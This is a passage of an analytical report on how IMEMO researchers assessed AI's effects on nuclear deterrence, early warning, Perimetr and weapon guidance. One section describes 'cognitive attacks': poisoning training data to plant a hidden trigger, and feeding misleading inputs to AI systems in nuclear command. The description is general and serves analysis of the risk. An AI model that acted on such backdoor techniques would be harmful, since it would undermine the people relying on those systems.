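# Military AI and strategic stability in the work of Moscow's IMEMO institute, 2018–2024

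## The Center, its authors and what they mean by strategic stability

The Primakov Institute of World Economy and International Relations (IMEMO) is a research institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences in Moscow. Between 2018 and 2024 a handful of its researchers, most of them in its Center for International Security, wrote about how artificial intelligence (AI) might affect nuclear deterrence, in which each nuclear power holds back from attacking because the other could still retaliate with a devastating attack. They mainly asked whether AI in warning systems, command posts and weapons would make a nuclear first strike more or less tempting. They also wrote about the international talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons.

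IMEMO says on its *About Us* page that its purpose is to study the main trends in world politics and the world economy and to supply an analytical basis for political decisions. It calls its research independent and non-partisan, and it also works with federal and regional authorities. Its sponsors and partners have included the Swiss defence ministry, which supported an IMEMO volume on arms control in 2020, and MGIMO, the Russian Foreign Ministry's university, which is its partner on the current yearbook.

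An argument from IMEMO is not a statement of Russian policy, although its author may well know the officials who make that policy. For example, in 2021 UN member states approved a report on information security that Russia's representative hailed as a triumph. Two years later Alexei Arbatov, the Center's head, wrote that the report's provisions were voluntary and very far from what states quietly do in practice.

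### The authors and their publications

The Center studies arms control and military policy. According to IMEMO's *Section for Non-Proliferation and Arms Limitation* page, one section covers nuclear reductions, limits on missile defence, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and control over conventional, naval and space weapons. Other units handle military economics, forecasting and information security. None of them specialises in AI, and the people who wrote about it had worked on older subjects first.

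Arbatov has headed the Center since 1994. According to the Russian International Affairs Council's *Aleksey Arbatov* profile, he advised the Soviet delegation at the talks on START I, the 1991 treaty that cut long-range nuclear weapons, and later became deputy chairman of the defence committee of the Duma, the lower house of parliament. Dmitry Stefanovich, a research fellow in the section for military economy and innovations, works on missiles, hypersonic weapons and the military use of space. Natalia Romashkina, a political scientist, has led the Center's information security group, which has two staff members listed on IMEMO's *Group of Information Security Problems* page. Konstantin Bogdanov holds a doctorate in engineering and heads the section for strategic analysis and forecasting. Sergei Oznobishchev runs the section for military-political analysis and teaches at MGIMO. Marianna Yevtodyeva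 coordinated and edited the institute's volumes with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

Pavel Karasev's affiliation with the Center is uncertain because he signed his 2020 article as a senior researcher of IMEMO and named no unit. It is safer to count him as an IMEMO author than as a Center author.

These researchers published only a few articles and chapters on AI. They appeared in the political science journal *Polis*, in the quarterly *Russia in Global Affairs*, on the website of the Russian International Affairs Council (a Moscow think tank) and in SIPRI volumes. AI is often one subject among several. IMEMO's *Russia* (2020), the institute's supplement to the Russian edition of the SIPRI Yearbook, has ten chapters in 175 pages, and one of them, by Karasev, deals with military AI. In the foreword, IMEMO's president, Alexander Dynkin, called the topic "innovative"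 (his quotation marks).

*Information Technologies and International Security* (Romashkina, Markov and Stefanovich, 2023) has four chapters, on information security at the UN, software flaws, supercomputers, and the effect of information technology on strategic stability. AI is a side topic in it. *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization* (Stefanovich, 2025) discusses AI after hypersonic weapons and before outer space. *Strategic Review 2025* (Bogdanov, Dobreva and colleagues, 2026), the yearbook produced with MGIMO, has a separate chapter on AI by Romashkina and Stefanovich.

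Other Russian specialists write about military AI in much more technical detail. Oleg Shakirov, a researcher on Russian foreign and security policy, surveyed the Russian-language literature in the European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023). He drew mainly on Russian military journals for early warning, the command of nuclear forces and their supporting services, and mainly on international relations journals for strategic stability and arms control. He found that the two groups of journals represent expert communities that overlap only occasionally. Military specialists concentrate on military and technical questions, while international relations specialists approach the same problems from the standpoint of diplomacy and politics.

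IMEMO belongs to the second community. Its authors are strongest on doctrine, treaties and what each side fears from the other. They have no special authority on how a given Russian system works internally, and when they describe such systems they rely on published military sources. Stefanovich, for instance, took his definition of military AI from an encyclopaedia of the Strategic Missile Forces, the branch that operates Russia's land-based nuclear missiles. The two communities connect here, but only through a civilian reading what military specialists had written.

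### Strategic stability in 1990 and in 2016

In this literature, strategic stability normally means a relationship between nuclear powers in which neither has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. The authors trace that meaning to a joint statement the Soviet Union and the United States adopted in Washington on 1 June 1990. In *Cyber Factors of Strategic Stability*, Karasev (2020) wrote that this was when the two superpowers first agreed on a common understanding of the term, and he considered its core still relevant thirty years later.

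Arbatov gave the background to Anufriev (2024) in *Past treaties have fulfilled their purpose*, an interview for the PIR Center, a Moscow institute specialising in nuclear non-proliferation. The arms treaties of the 1970s rested on parity, meaning roughly equal US and Soviet forces. By the 1980s parity no longer reassured anyone, because both countries had put several warheads on each missile. Each side therefore had far more warheads than the other had missiles, submarines and bombers.

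Suppose that two sides each have 100 missiles in silos, with ten warheads on each missile, and that destroying a silo takes two warheads. An attacker could fire 20 missiles, destroy all 100 of the other side's, and keep 80 in reserve. Whichever side fired first would win the exchange, even though the forces were equal. If each missile carried only one warhead, destroying all 100 silos would take 200 missiles. An attacker that fired all 100 of its missiles would destroy only 50 silos and have none left to face the other side's remaining 50, so neither side would gain by firing first.

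The 1990 statement was meant to steer the next treaties towards the second situation. Arbatov finds three principles in it, all intended to remove incentives for a first strike. The parties were to reduce the concentration of warheads on delivery vehicles. They were to give priority to weapons that could survive an attack, such as missiles on submarines or mobile launchers. And they were to seek a suitable relationship between offensive and defensive weapons, since a country with good missile defences might hope to strike first and then intercept the victim's remaining missiles.

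Specialists disagree about whether this amounts to a definition. Viktor Koltunov, a retired major general who had been deputy chief of the General Staff's treaty department, maintains that the document does not define strategic stability and that nobody had set out to define it. Arbatov concedes much of this. He told Anufriev that the text was convoluted, a compromise between two governments and apparently also between factions inside each, and that the definition is indirect and "somewhat masked". He still thinks a careful reader can find it.

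He also argues that the principles worked. Between START I and the implementation of New START, the 2010 treaty that followed it, the two countries cut their strategic warheads sevenfold and their delivery vehicles threefold, so each vehicle now carries, on average, less than half as many warheads as before. Up to 70 per cent of each side's warheads are on submarines or, in Russia's case, on submarines and mobile land-based missiles. There was less success with missile defence, since in 2002 the United States left the treaty that limited it, but Arbatov is confident that Russian missiles can overcome any American defence for the foreseeable future.

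These numbers fit the principles but don't prove that the principles produced them, since the end of the Cold War and the cost of the arsenals would have pushed in the same direction. Arbatov's own recollections include a counterexample. START II, signed in 1993, would have eliminated all land-based intercontinental missiles with multiple warheads, a direct application of the first principle. The Duma resisted because these missiles were the backbone of the Russian force and expensive to replace, and it did not ratify the treaty until 2000. But Koltunov's objection concerns the origin of the definition more than its usefulness. Karasev and Arbatov read the statement the same way, and their arguments about AI depend on the idea rather than on its origin.

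On 25 June 2016 Russia and China issued a joint statement on what they called "global strategic stability". According to Karasev, the new term extends strategic stability from a military category, derived from the state of nuclear weapons, to the whole condition of international security. To call an AI system destabilising under the 1990 meaning, a critic must show that it gives a nuclear power a reason to fire first, for example by exposing submarines that used to be safe. Almost any use of AI that worsens relations between states could be called destabilising under the 2016 meaning.

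Information technology is the obvious example. Arbatov noted in his foreword to the book by Romashkina and colleagues that Russia and China see the main danger in its power to sway public opinion and destabilise political systems, while Western governments want narrower rules on its military use. An AI-written propaganda campaign would fall under the broad concept but usually not under the narrow one. The broad concept includes things that matter, but it is much harder to test, and a government can stretch it to cover whatever it dislikes.

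Official Russian usage does not fully match either document. A presidential paper of 2013, which Karasev quotes, already listed the hostile use of information technology as a threat to strategic stability. In arms control, however, Moscow has sought an agreement on all strategic weapons, nuclear and non-nuclear, that still emphasizes discouraging a first strike. Stefanovich calls the focus on first strikes the "narrow" understanding and notes that it does nothing to prevent fighting below the nuclear threshold, where new technologies offer more and more possibilities.

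The meaning of "strategic stability" can vary even within the Center's own work. In May 2024 Arbatov argued that nobody was worried about a strategic nuclear strike despite the war in Ukraine, and he credited past treaties for this. In the introduction to the *Strategic Review* that Arbatov edited, Bogdanov and colleagues describe the system of strategic stability as still unstable at the end of 2025, alongside new crises and the decay of arms control. The difference is partly due to timing, since New START was by then about to expire and they thought the risk of nuclear escalation had risen again that autumn. The introduction also seems to use the term more loosely. From here on, this report uses "strategic stability" in its 1990 sense unless otherwise noted.

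### Launch on warning

How much AI could affect the incentive to strike first depends on how a country plans to use its missiles. It may plan to strike first, to retaliate after absorbing an attack, or to launch on warning, which means firing after detecting an attack but before the incoming warheads land. Karasev writes that Russia has adopted launch on warning.

The reason is that since the 1980s both sides have had warheads accurate and powerful enough to destroy missile silos, so a missile in a silo may be lost unless it is launched before the attack arrives. Satellites detect the enemy launch, and radars confirm it somewhat later. Officers assess the data and report to the leadership, which must decide whether to launch, and the order then has to reach the missile crews. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, and one from a nearby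 submarine can take far less. Detection, confirmation and assessment leave less time for the decision. Arbatov speaks of minutes or, as he recalls President Putin once saying, even seconds.

Launch on warning leaves little time to check an alarm, and warning systems do make mistakes. In 1983 a Soviet satellite signalled a missile attack, and Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the warning to be false. Arbatov adds that the early-warning system could itself come under nuclear, conventional, cyber or directed-energy attack. He concludes that both countries should depend less on launch on warning and more on weapons that can survive a first strike. Others have looked to better software, and Karasev argued in 2020 that AI might reduce the risk of a mistaken launch.

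Russian distinguishes *vstrechnyy udar*, launch on warning in the strict sense, from *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar*, which English speakers sometimes render as launch under attack. Anufriev presented Arbatov with an account by Pavel Podvig of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who relied on Gennady Khromov, a veteran of the Soviet military industry. In Podvig's account, the Soviet version required some enemy warheads to reach Soviet territory before the retaliatory launch, and the warning system only gave time to ready the missiles. Arbatov instead explained the term by saying that Russia might not manage to launch everything before the first warheads fell, because flight times vary and the northern bases would be hit earlier. Submarines, mobile missiles and bombers that had taken off in time would then strike back.

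The two explanations have different consequences for false alarms. If a warhead must land before the leadership gives the launch order, a faulty sensor cannot start a nuclear war on its own. If early hits are only a result of geography, the leadership could give the order on sensor data alone. Arbatov did not say directly which rule applies today. He said only that planners presumably size the retaliatory strike differently in different circumstances, and he pointed to the vast sums Russia spends on submarines, mobile missiles and hardened command centres. This spending makes most sense for a country that does not want to rely entirely on warning of an attack.

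### Decision support and onboard AI

"Military AI" covers software with very different uses. The encyclopaedia that Stefanovich used defines it as a field of research in which models, systems and devices imitate human perception and reasoning in military affairs. For the Strategic Missile Forces, the encyclopaedia lists decision-support systems, intelligent weapons (primarily missile guidance) and expert systems, which store specialists' knowledge and draw conclusions from it. Stefanovich found the definition somewhat limited because it mainly fits "narrow" AI, which is software designed for a set task.

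In his 2019 article for the Russian International Affairs Council, Stefanovich called it extremely important to distinguish AI that helps commanders make and carry out decisions from onboard AI that guides a weapon. A decision-support system analyses data or proposes options for a human commander. For example, it might combine satellite and radar readings to estimate the size of an attack, or help plan the retaliation. Perimetr, the Soviet-built backup system for passing on launch orders, also belongs on the command side, however automated it is. Onboard AI is software that guides the missile, drone or other weapon carrying it, such as a hypersonic glider that ground controllers can hardly direct in flight.

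The two kinds of software can fail in different ways. If a decision-support system mistakes a harmless event for an attack, somebody still has to accept that conclusion and act on it before it does harm. Onboard software fails after the decision, when there may be no one left who can intervene. The two therefore need different remedies, since training officers to doubt the screen does nothing about a missile already in flight, and a rule on target selection by drones does not prevent false alarms at a warning centre. The Geneva talks, held under the 1980 UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, deal chiefly with weapons that select and attack targets themselves, and so mostly with onboard software.

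Stefanovich kept the division in 2025 but called it rough, because the categories can overlap, especially in drone swarms. Software spread across a swarm may steer each drone and also assign targets among them. Otherwise, a headquarters would assign the targets with a planning program, and an officer would approve the result.

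## AI in Russia's nuclear command, early warning and missiles

Stefanovich described AI in Russia's own nuclear forces in two overlapping texts, a 2019 article for the Russian International Affairs Council and a chapter in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020), which Petr Topychkanov edited for SIPRI. He also took part in a February 2019 workshop in Colombo on machine learning and autonomy in nuclear forces, held by SIPRI and the Pathfinder Foundation. Stefanovich begins both texts by saying that the Russian armed forces use AI, or plan to use it, in logistics, maintenance, early warning, nuclear command and combat. Because this wording covers both deployed equipment and research ideas, the status of each technology is clear only from the details.

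The encyclopaedia from which he took his definition of military AI divides the research into three areas. Knowledge-based systems apply facts and rules that specialists have written down. Neural systems learn patterns from examples. Heuristic search looks for a good solution when there are too many options to check one by one, using rules of thumb to skip unpromising ones.

An expert system is a knowledge-based system. Its solver, or inference engine, applies a knowledge base to the case at hand. Other software adds new knowledge, a language processor lets the user ask questions, and an explanation component shows the steps behind the answer. Suppose a technician enters that a launcher's hydraulic pressure is falling. The solver finds the rules that fit and infers that a seal is leaking. The explanation component lists those rules, so a technician who knows the launcher can spot one that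 doesn't apply. The encyclopaedia entry was online by 2011, before most of the recent progress in neural networks, which usually can't explain their answers this way.

### Supply and maintenance

The evidence is firmest on supply and maintenance, because Stefanovich could cite published research on them. In 2015 four Russian researchers proposed an automated system for supplying units armed with road-mobile intercontinental missiles in peacetime and wartime. They expected it to improve management, keep communications working under electronic attack and reduce how much information units transmit. They published a mathematical model, and Stefanovich does not report that anyone built the system.

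In 2018 another group presented a neural network that predicts how much longer a piece of equipment will keep working. It weights each diagnostic sign by how informative it is about the remaining life. The researchers had in mind the Strategic Missile Forces, which keep many old missiles in service by repeatedly extending their planned life. A full-scale experiment on air conditioning equipment confirmed that the model worked. (Stefanovich names the equipment in the 2019 article; in the 2020 chapter he writes only that it was non-military.) Air conditioners run constantly and break down often enough to provide plenty of examples, whereas an intercontinental missile stands idle for decades and flies at most once. The experiment is therefore fairly weak evidence of how well the method would work on missiles.

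Even a finished predictive maintenance system for launchers would be among the less worrying uses of AI. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2025) reported that one presenter in a series of workshops saw little if any risk to stability or nuclear control in logistics and predictive maintenance. A wrong prediction might leave a launcher out of service, but it would not create a false alarm.

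### Early warning and the planning of retaliation

In early warning, Stefanovich sees two main tasks for AI: assessing the threat and forecasting the damage. Software could estimate the size and origin of an attack and the attacker's possible intentions, then quickly draft a response. He names no Russian system that does this, so it counts as a possibility. Estimating intentions looks like the hardest part. Radar can show where warheads are heading, but not whether the attacker wants to disarm Russia or frighten it with a limited strike. History also offers too few nuclear crises to train machine-learning systems well, as Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) note in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*.

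Once the leadership turns to retaliation, AI would combine data from several sources in real time, help move forces out of the way of incoming strikes and improve the plan for striking back. Stefanovich describes these uses in the future tense, but in his conclusions he writes that elements of AI already support human decisions in the Strategic Missile Forces. He gives no source for this claim and no example of such a system, though it is one of the most important factual claims in either text.

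Other researchers disagree about how far any country has integrated AI into its nuclear systems. Su and colleagues write that AI has not yet been directly associated with the early-warning improvements needed for launch on warning, although many nuclear-armed states have explored the idea. Participants in the FAS workshops thought that AI was already part of some nuclear command systems, mainly in early warning and signal processing. Part of the disagreement may be about definitions, since some specialists would call software that filters radar signals AI and others would call it ordinary computing.

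Topychkanov described the long history of such automation in his chapter on Russian nuclear forces in an earlier SIPRI volume, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, edited by Boulanin (2019). A Soviet general reported in the early 1970s that computers could compare repeated radar observations to remove random errors, then calculate a missile's altitude, direction, speed and time of arrival. The integrated warning system that the Soviet Union planned in 1972 was to gather data from its various sensors automatically.

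Stefanovich worries that officers may form their views entirely from a machine's conclusions, even if they still assess the situation, make the decision and use the weapon themselves. Anyone who tampered with the data going into the machine could then do far more harm than before.

Early warning has always carried this danger in the literal sense, because nobody can see a missile launch on another continent without instruments. AI would add interpretation to the measurements. In 1983 Petrov's screen showed five incoming missiles, and when other information did not settle whether the attack was real, he relied largely on instinct. If the screen had also shown an estimate of American intentions and a recommended response, he would have had to reject that analysis as well as the sensor data.

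Michael Horowitz argues in a chapter of Boulanin's volume that a future Petrov might not do so, because people who have seen an algorithm succeed many times tend to stop questioning it. Psychologists call this automation bias. Horowitz thinks it unlikely that a false alarm would get through this way, but considers the risk real. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, writing for SIPRI (2025), add that opaque recommendations can bias a commander towards acting, even when the software is not part of the nuclear forces. An expert system's explanation component would give a sceptical officer something to examine, if there was time to read it.

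A little evidence suggests that Russian crews still use their own judgement. Shakirov's survey for the European Leadership Network includes an account of one missile launch that radars and command posts detected. Personnel analysed the missile's parameters and then made the final decision on whether the launch was genuine. Stefanovich wants to preserve this practice, but the people and equipment agreed in this case, so it doesn't show what a crew would do if the equipment were wrong.

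### Perimetr

Topychkanov describes Perimetr in much more detail than Stefanovich does. The Soviet government decided to develop it in 1974, and it became operational in 1985. It is designed to launch all remaining missiles if a first strike has killed the leadership or cut its communications. People can activate it, or it can activate itself when its sensors confirm a nuclear attack. It then sends a yes-or-no request to the General Staff, which passes it to the president if he is alive and reachable. If the General Staff does not answer, the request goes to the president's nuclear briefcase, and after that to any command centre of the Strategic Missile Forces. Perimetr starts the retaliation only if nobody replies. Authorised commanders can see every change in its status and cancel it at any stage.

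Topychkanov concludes that Perimetr keeps a human in the loop, and Stefanovich writes the same. But in the sequence Topychkanov describes, people can stop a launch and nobody has to approve it. If everyone who could stop it is dead, there is no human in the loop in any useful sense. Page Stoutland, who wrote the chapter on American forces in Boulanin's volume, writes that the Soviet system would, under certain conditions, launch missiles without a human in the loop. Stefanovich prefers to see Perimetr as one more channel for passing on orders, using signal rockets that transmit them in flight. He calls the automatic issuing of launch orders a theoretical possibility, but adds that a fully automated launch is technically feasible and that elements of it "may be in place already".

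Experts disagree about what the Soviet Union built. According to a 2001 book edited by Podvig, the full system never came into use and only the command rockets worked. In 2009 Valery Yarynich, a former officer of the missile forces and the General Staff, described a fully capable system and said upgrades were continuing. Russia took Perimetr out of operation in 1995. In 2011 the commander of the Strategic Missile Forces, Sergei Karakayev, confirmed it was working again, and Russian officials have never explained why they revived it. None of this requires AI in the modern sense, since a fixed series of requests is ordinary automation.

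Topychkanov finds it hard to imagine Perimetr activating without a nuclear attack, because its sensors must first confirm one. But he also reports many false alarms from the Soviet early-warning system, so this is not entirely reassuring. Perimetr's requests for a reply from the General Staff, the president and the command centres seem a better safeguard, because a faulty sensor would not silence all of them. A false alarm during a general communications failure would be more dangerous.

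Stefanovich worries that if strategic stability deteriorated rapidly, the Russian government might again consider delegating launch authority to Perimetr in advance. In the 2020 chapter he adds the example of the United States deploying intermediate-range and shorter-range missiles in Europe. He does not explain the connection, but it is probably the missiles' short flight time. Leaders who might be killed before they could decide have more reason to arrange for a launch order to be sent without them.

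His footnote leads to a November 2018 interview with Viktor Esin, a retired general and former chief of staff of the Strategic Missile Forces. Topychkanov used the same interview and came close to the opposite conclusion. Esin said that Perimetr was working and had been upgraded, but that it would lose its effectiveness if the United States put such missiles in Europe, because too few Russian weapons would survive a first strike. Russia, he said, would then have to adopt a pre-emptive strike doctrine. Topychkanov reasons that such a doctrine would make Perimetr less important, because leaders who strike first are still alive to give the order and need carefully calibrated plans for limited nuclear use. By the time automatic retaliation became relevant, Russia would have fired part of its arsenal and lost another part.

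Topychkanov compares the 39,197 warheads the Soviet Union had in 1985 with an estimated 6,850 in Russia in 2018, of which 1,420 were operationally deployed, to show how little would remain. The comparison proves less than he suggests, because Russia would not need thousands of surviving warheads to do terrible damage, and American missiles in Germany would not make Russian submarines at sea any easier to find. Stefanovich's scenario is plausible if a sizeable force would survive but the leadership might not, though delegation would achieve little if Esin is right about the losses. The interview supports Topychkanov more directly as evidence of Russian military thinking, since Esin spoke of pre-emption.

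Stefanovich's condition is closer to being met than it was in 2020. The United States left the treaty banning these missiles in 2019. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, it then ignored Russian proposals for a mutual moratorium, prepared to deploy such missiles in Germany and the Philippines, and stationed some temporarily for exercises. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, without a nuclear warhead, at a Ukrainian missile plant. In August 2025, while the United States was still preparing its deployment in Germany, Russia abandoned its own moratorium. It has since been preparing to station Oreshniks in Belarus.

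In their introduction, Bogdanov and colleagues warn that deployments by both sides would recreate the situation before 1987, when missiles with short flight times threatened Soviet decision-making centres. They don't mention Perimetr there. There appears to be no public report that Russia has changed its launch authority, but this is weak evidence that nothing has changed, because Karakayev announced Perimetr's return only after it had happened.

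### Targeting, guidance and the Poseidon drone

Stefanovich considers targeting the most promising use of AI in nuclear combat itself. Image-processing software could identify a target's type, exact location and vulnerable parts. Planners could then distribute warheads better and choose a suitable explosive yield for each target. He says the technology makes this possible but does not claim that Russian planners already do it.

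Ground controllers can hardly direct a hypersonic glider like the Avangard, because plasma, an electrically charged gas, builds up around it in the atmosphere and interferes with signals. Stefanovich writes that sophisticated onboard guidance seems an appropriate solution, but he is inferring this from physics, not reporting on the Avangard's software. The plasma also hampers the glider's internal sensors, he writes, so better software would still have to work with poor information.

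He cites tactical cruise missiles as an area where research is already under way, and he expects longer-range weapons to use similar but hardened technology. His source is a 2017 article in the newspaper *Izvestia* whose headline said self-learning cruise missiles would arrive in 2050. Yet he concludes that missiles and anti-missile systems already use AI for guidance and control. This can be consistent with the 2050 date if "AI" includes simpler automatic guidance, but then his conclusion is much less striking.

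AI might also help warheads get past missile defences. A defender has to tell real warheads from dummies and predict where the real ones will go. Stefanovich reports that AI could make a dummy behave like a real warhead and randomly change the real warhead's path.

Poseidon is a nuclear-powered underwater drone that Russia was still testing when Stefanovich wrote about it. Autonomy matters under water because signals may not reach the vehicle, or an enemy may intercept them and locate it. In 2019 Stefanovich said Poseidon could deliver megaton-class nuclear warheads, and could also gather information or lay mines precisely. In 2020 he put more emphasis on the non-nuclear tasks. He considered AI useful for all of them, but very dangerous if the drones got out of control or if several of them clashed with an adversary's drones.

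Topychkanov writes that Poseidon should in theory stay under human supervision throughout its mission, communicating through antennas that trail behind it. Maintaining contact without revealing its position is difficult, especially in combat. Little more was publicly known by 2025, when Chernavskikh and Palayer wrote for SIPRI that Poseidon "will reportedly operate autonomously when deployed".

### How much open sources can support

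Both authors rely largely on material published by the Russian state and press, such as the official encyclopaedia, Kremlin transcripts, news agency reports and interviews with generals. This material is good evidence of what the armed forces want and what their commanders will say in public, but poor evidence of what software runs in a command post. In October 2018, for example, Putin said that any aggressor should expect inevitable retaliation. Topychkanov counts this remark as confirmation that Perimetr works, although the words he quotes do not mention the system.

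Some of the evidence is also old. Topychkanov writes that early warning decayed after the Soviet collapse and that launch on warning then ceased to be central to Russian plans. Karasev, a year later, treated launch on warning as current policy. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST 2020) likewise says the system was in bad shape after 1991, with several radars outside Russia's new borders and most of the satellites worn out or nearly so. But Topychkanov's source for the military's reduced reliance on early warning is an article from 2002, which can't establish what the system was like in 2019, let alone whether it used AI.

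Stefanovich wrote in Topychkanov's volume that nuclear-armed states often avoid transparency about command procedures and targeting, and that outsiders can misjudge Russia's nuclear capabilities in ways that affect how threatened they feel. In 2025 he suggested some openness about the procedures for using decision-support systems, including those in early warning. A government could disclose who must confirm an alarm, and on what evidence, without publishing the software.

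## How AI could strengthen or weaken strategic stability

Karasev's 2020 article gives IMEMO's fullest argument about AI and stability. He starts from each country's nuclear doctrine, then considers whether AI changes how many weapons would survive an attack, what happens if software fails or an enemy corrupts it, and whether the victim could identify the culprit in time.

### Better sensors and the incentive to strike first

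Karasev sees a clear benefit for a country that launches on warning, as he says Russia does. If software analyses radar and satellite data better, the leadership is less likely to fire missiles because of a false alarm. Expert systems could also process more information in the few minutes available, leaving people more time to decide.

The extra time helps only if leaders use it to think, and a military could instead plan to launch sooner. Karasev himself quotes the German researchers Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer, who accept that speed is an advantage in battle but see "some remainder of human slowness" as useful once a conflict endangers strategic stability.

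Software that finds patterns in sensor data can find weapons that used to be hidden. Karasev gives the example of sea drones that detect missile submarines. Countries expect these submarines to survive an attack. If an enemy could find them, it would gain more by striking first, and their owner would have more reason to fire before losing them.

An illustration with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose a country has 10 submarines at sea. The number it can expect to survive an attack is:

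10 × (1 − chance of being found × chance of being destroyed once found)

If each of 10 submarines has a 0.05 chance of being found, and a 0.9 chance of being destroyed once found, about 9.6 survive on average. If the chance of being found rises to 0.5, the average falls to 5.5.

Five or six submarines could still do terrible damage, so this average alone would probably not tempt anyone to attack. But a single method that can find a whole fleet at once is much more dangerous than a gradual improvement in finding submarines one by one. If each submarine has a separate 50 per cent chance of being found, the attacker has roughly a 1 in 3,000 chance of destroying all ten. If a new sensing method instead has a 50 per cent chance of revealing the whole fleet and otherwise reveals nothing, the average number of survivors is still 5.5, but the chance of destroying all ten rises to about 17 per cent.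 If the attacker waited until it saw all ten before deciding, its chance would be about 35 per cent.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, doubts that such a method is close. Sensors in narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, could give early warning of passing submarines, and the US Office of Naval Research has tried to build software that tracks better than people do. But underwater drones must stay quiet for long periods on little power, and communicating under water is difficult. Monitoring even British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known chokepoints, would take so many sensors that the searcher would need better batteries and smaller electronics as well as AI.

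Mobile missiles on land are also protected because an attacker that locates a launcher must pass its position to a weapon, and the launcher may move before the weapon arrives. In the formula, this lowers the chance that a launcher is destroyed once found. Horowitz accepts that the danger to submarines and mobile missiles would grow if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts assume.

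### Corrupted data and unidentified attackers

AI can itself be a target. Karasev distinguishes an ordinary cyberattack, in which an intruder breaks into a computer, from what he calls a cognitive attack, which exploits the way software processes data. An attacker can tamper with the training examples to plant a hidden trigger, so that the system works normally until it receives a particular pattern, or can use an understanding of the finished system to feed it misleading data. Experiments with image recognition have shown that tiny changes to a picture can completely change the result. Protection against hacking is not enough, because the attacker may not need to break into the computer.

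An attacker can also combine the two methods by entering a network and replacing the data that an operator sees. The operator then makes a wrong decision while the equipment appears to be working. This weakens the common assurance that a person will check the machine, because that person can do little to detect the error without another source of information that the attacker has not compromised.

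Nuclear command systems have had some protection against cyberattack because they are old, custom-built and cut off from public networks. Karasev argues that this protection is weakening as governments modernise the systems. The Russian Defence Ministry, for example, announced that the Strategic Missile Forces would switch entirely to digital data transmission by 2020. Even isolated systems can be infected, as Iran's closed nuclear facilities were, apparently through a removable storage device. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office reported critical vulnerabilities in almost all the major weapons programmes that underwent operational tests between 2012 and 2017. It did not name the weapons, but the *New York Times* reported that they included new missile submarines and a new land-based nuclear missile.

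Even a victim that notices an attack may not know who is responsible. Karasev writes that existing methods cannot trace a cyberattack quickly and accurately, and that a third party could deliberately make one country look guilty. In a crisis between nuclear powers, this could cause an escalation that neither wanted. He concludes that a small country, or even a terrorist group, could indirectly affect the nuclear balance.

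His own evidence suggests that this would be hard for a terrorist group, though many states could afford it. He cites an estimate that Stuxnet, the program that infected the Iranian facilities, cost $100 million to develop, and he writes that the most destructive attacks require a team of specialists and models of the target.

Whether a cyberattack would favour the side that strikes first depends on which system it disrupts, and when. Arbatov (2019), in *A New Era of Arms Control*, suggested that an attack on the command systems of strategic forces might do more harm to a planned first strike than to retaliation, because a first strike needs much better coordination and precision. An attack on early-warning satellites, however, could help the side that strikes first.

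Karasev concludes that AI has "an equally great potential" to strengthen or degrade stability. He also admits that any assessment "can only be hypothetical", because nobody has accumulated experience of using the new technologies in nuclear command. Without that experience, he has no basis for calling the two effects equal. His article is more useful for explaining how each effect could occur. Six years later, Horowitz still found no empirical evidence that could settle the question.

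### Conventional weapons that can reach nuclear forces

A country could lose part of its nuclear force without a nuclear attack. In his 2025 article, written in late 2024, Stefanovich argues that non-nuclear weapons are approaching nuclear ones in the strategic tasks they can perform, though not in destructive power. In *Arms and Diplomacy* (2020), Arbatov puts the most powerful conventional warhead at 10 tonnes of TNT and the smallest nuclear charge at 300 tonnes, but a non-nuclear weapon can still disable a radar.

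Arbatov (2019) writes in *Nuclear Deterrence* that existing cruise missiles could destroy targets such as warning radars, light shelters for mobile missiles, submarines in port, bombers at their bases, forward depots for nuclear warheads and the ground stations that control spacecraft. He is much less sure that conventional weapons could destroy missile silos, underground command posts or mobile launchers.

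All the vulnerable targets could come under attack in a regional war between Russia and NATO, even if neither side wanted a nuclear war. Many of the missiles can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and the side under attack can't tell which until it explodes. Arbatov thinks precise conventional weapons have made nuclear use more likely, although governments first saw them as an alternative to nuclear weapons that would make nuclear use less likely.

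AI could make these attacks easier. Stefanovich expects better onboard control to improve long-range precision weapons and loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target. Machine learning could also speed up intelligence analysis. He sees strikes on nuclear command systems, on the ground and in space, as the greatest threat where space security and cybersecurity overlap. A country that lost a warning satellite in a conventional war might reasonably fear that a nuclear attack was next.

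Drones have developed differently from what many specialists expected. Yevtodyeva (2024), in *New Trends in the Procurement and Use of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, sorts them into four generations: remotely controlled, automated, autonomous and self-learning. Developed countries mainly have the first two in service and are still developing the other two, although there is some information about possible test use. Several countries have also worked on AI-controlled swarms, but she knew of no reported successes.

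Armies have turned to large numbers of cheap drones. Yevtodyeva reports that the United States bought about 1,210 medium and large drones in 2012 but only a few in 2022. She cites one estimate that Ukraine was losing up to 10,000 drones of all kinds a month. She mentions in passing that drones had attacked Russian military airfields, but she does not analyse nuclear stability.

In May 2024 Ukrainian drones struck an early-warning radar near Armavir in southern Russia, and in June 2025 small drones launched from trucks hit long-range bombers at several Russian airbases. Arbatov's 2019 remark that unmanned aircraft did not yet play a significant role at the strategic level is therefore out of date. His list of vulnerable targets has held up better, since it included both radars and bombers at base. Neither attack required self-learning drones, so low cost and surprise may matter as much as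 advanced AI.

Russia did not respond to either attack with nuclear weapons, but two cases are too few to be confident that it would show the same restraint after another. Bogdanov (2025) warns in *Do Not Invite Disaster* that supporters of strategic deterrence underestimate the nuclear risks that new non-nuclear strategic weapons create.

### Missiles that survive and get through defences

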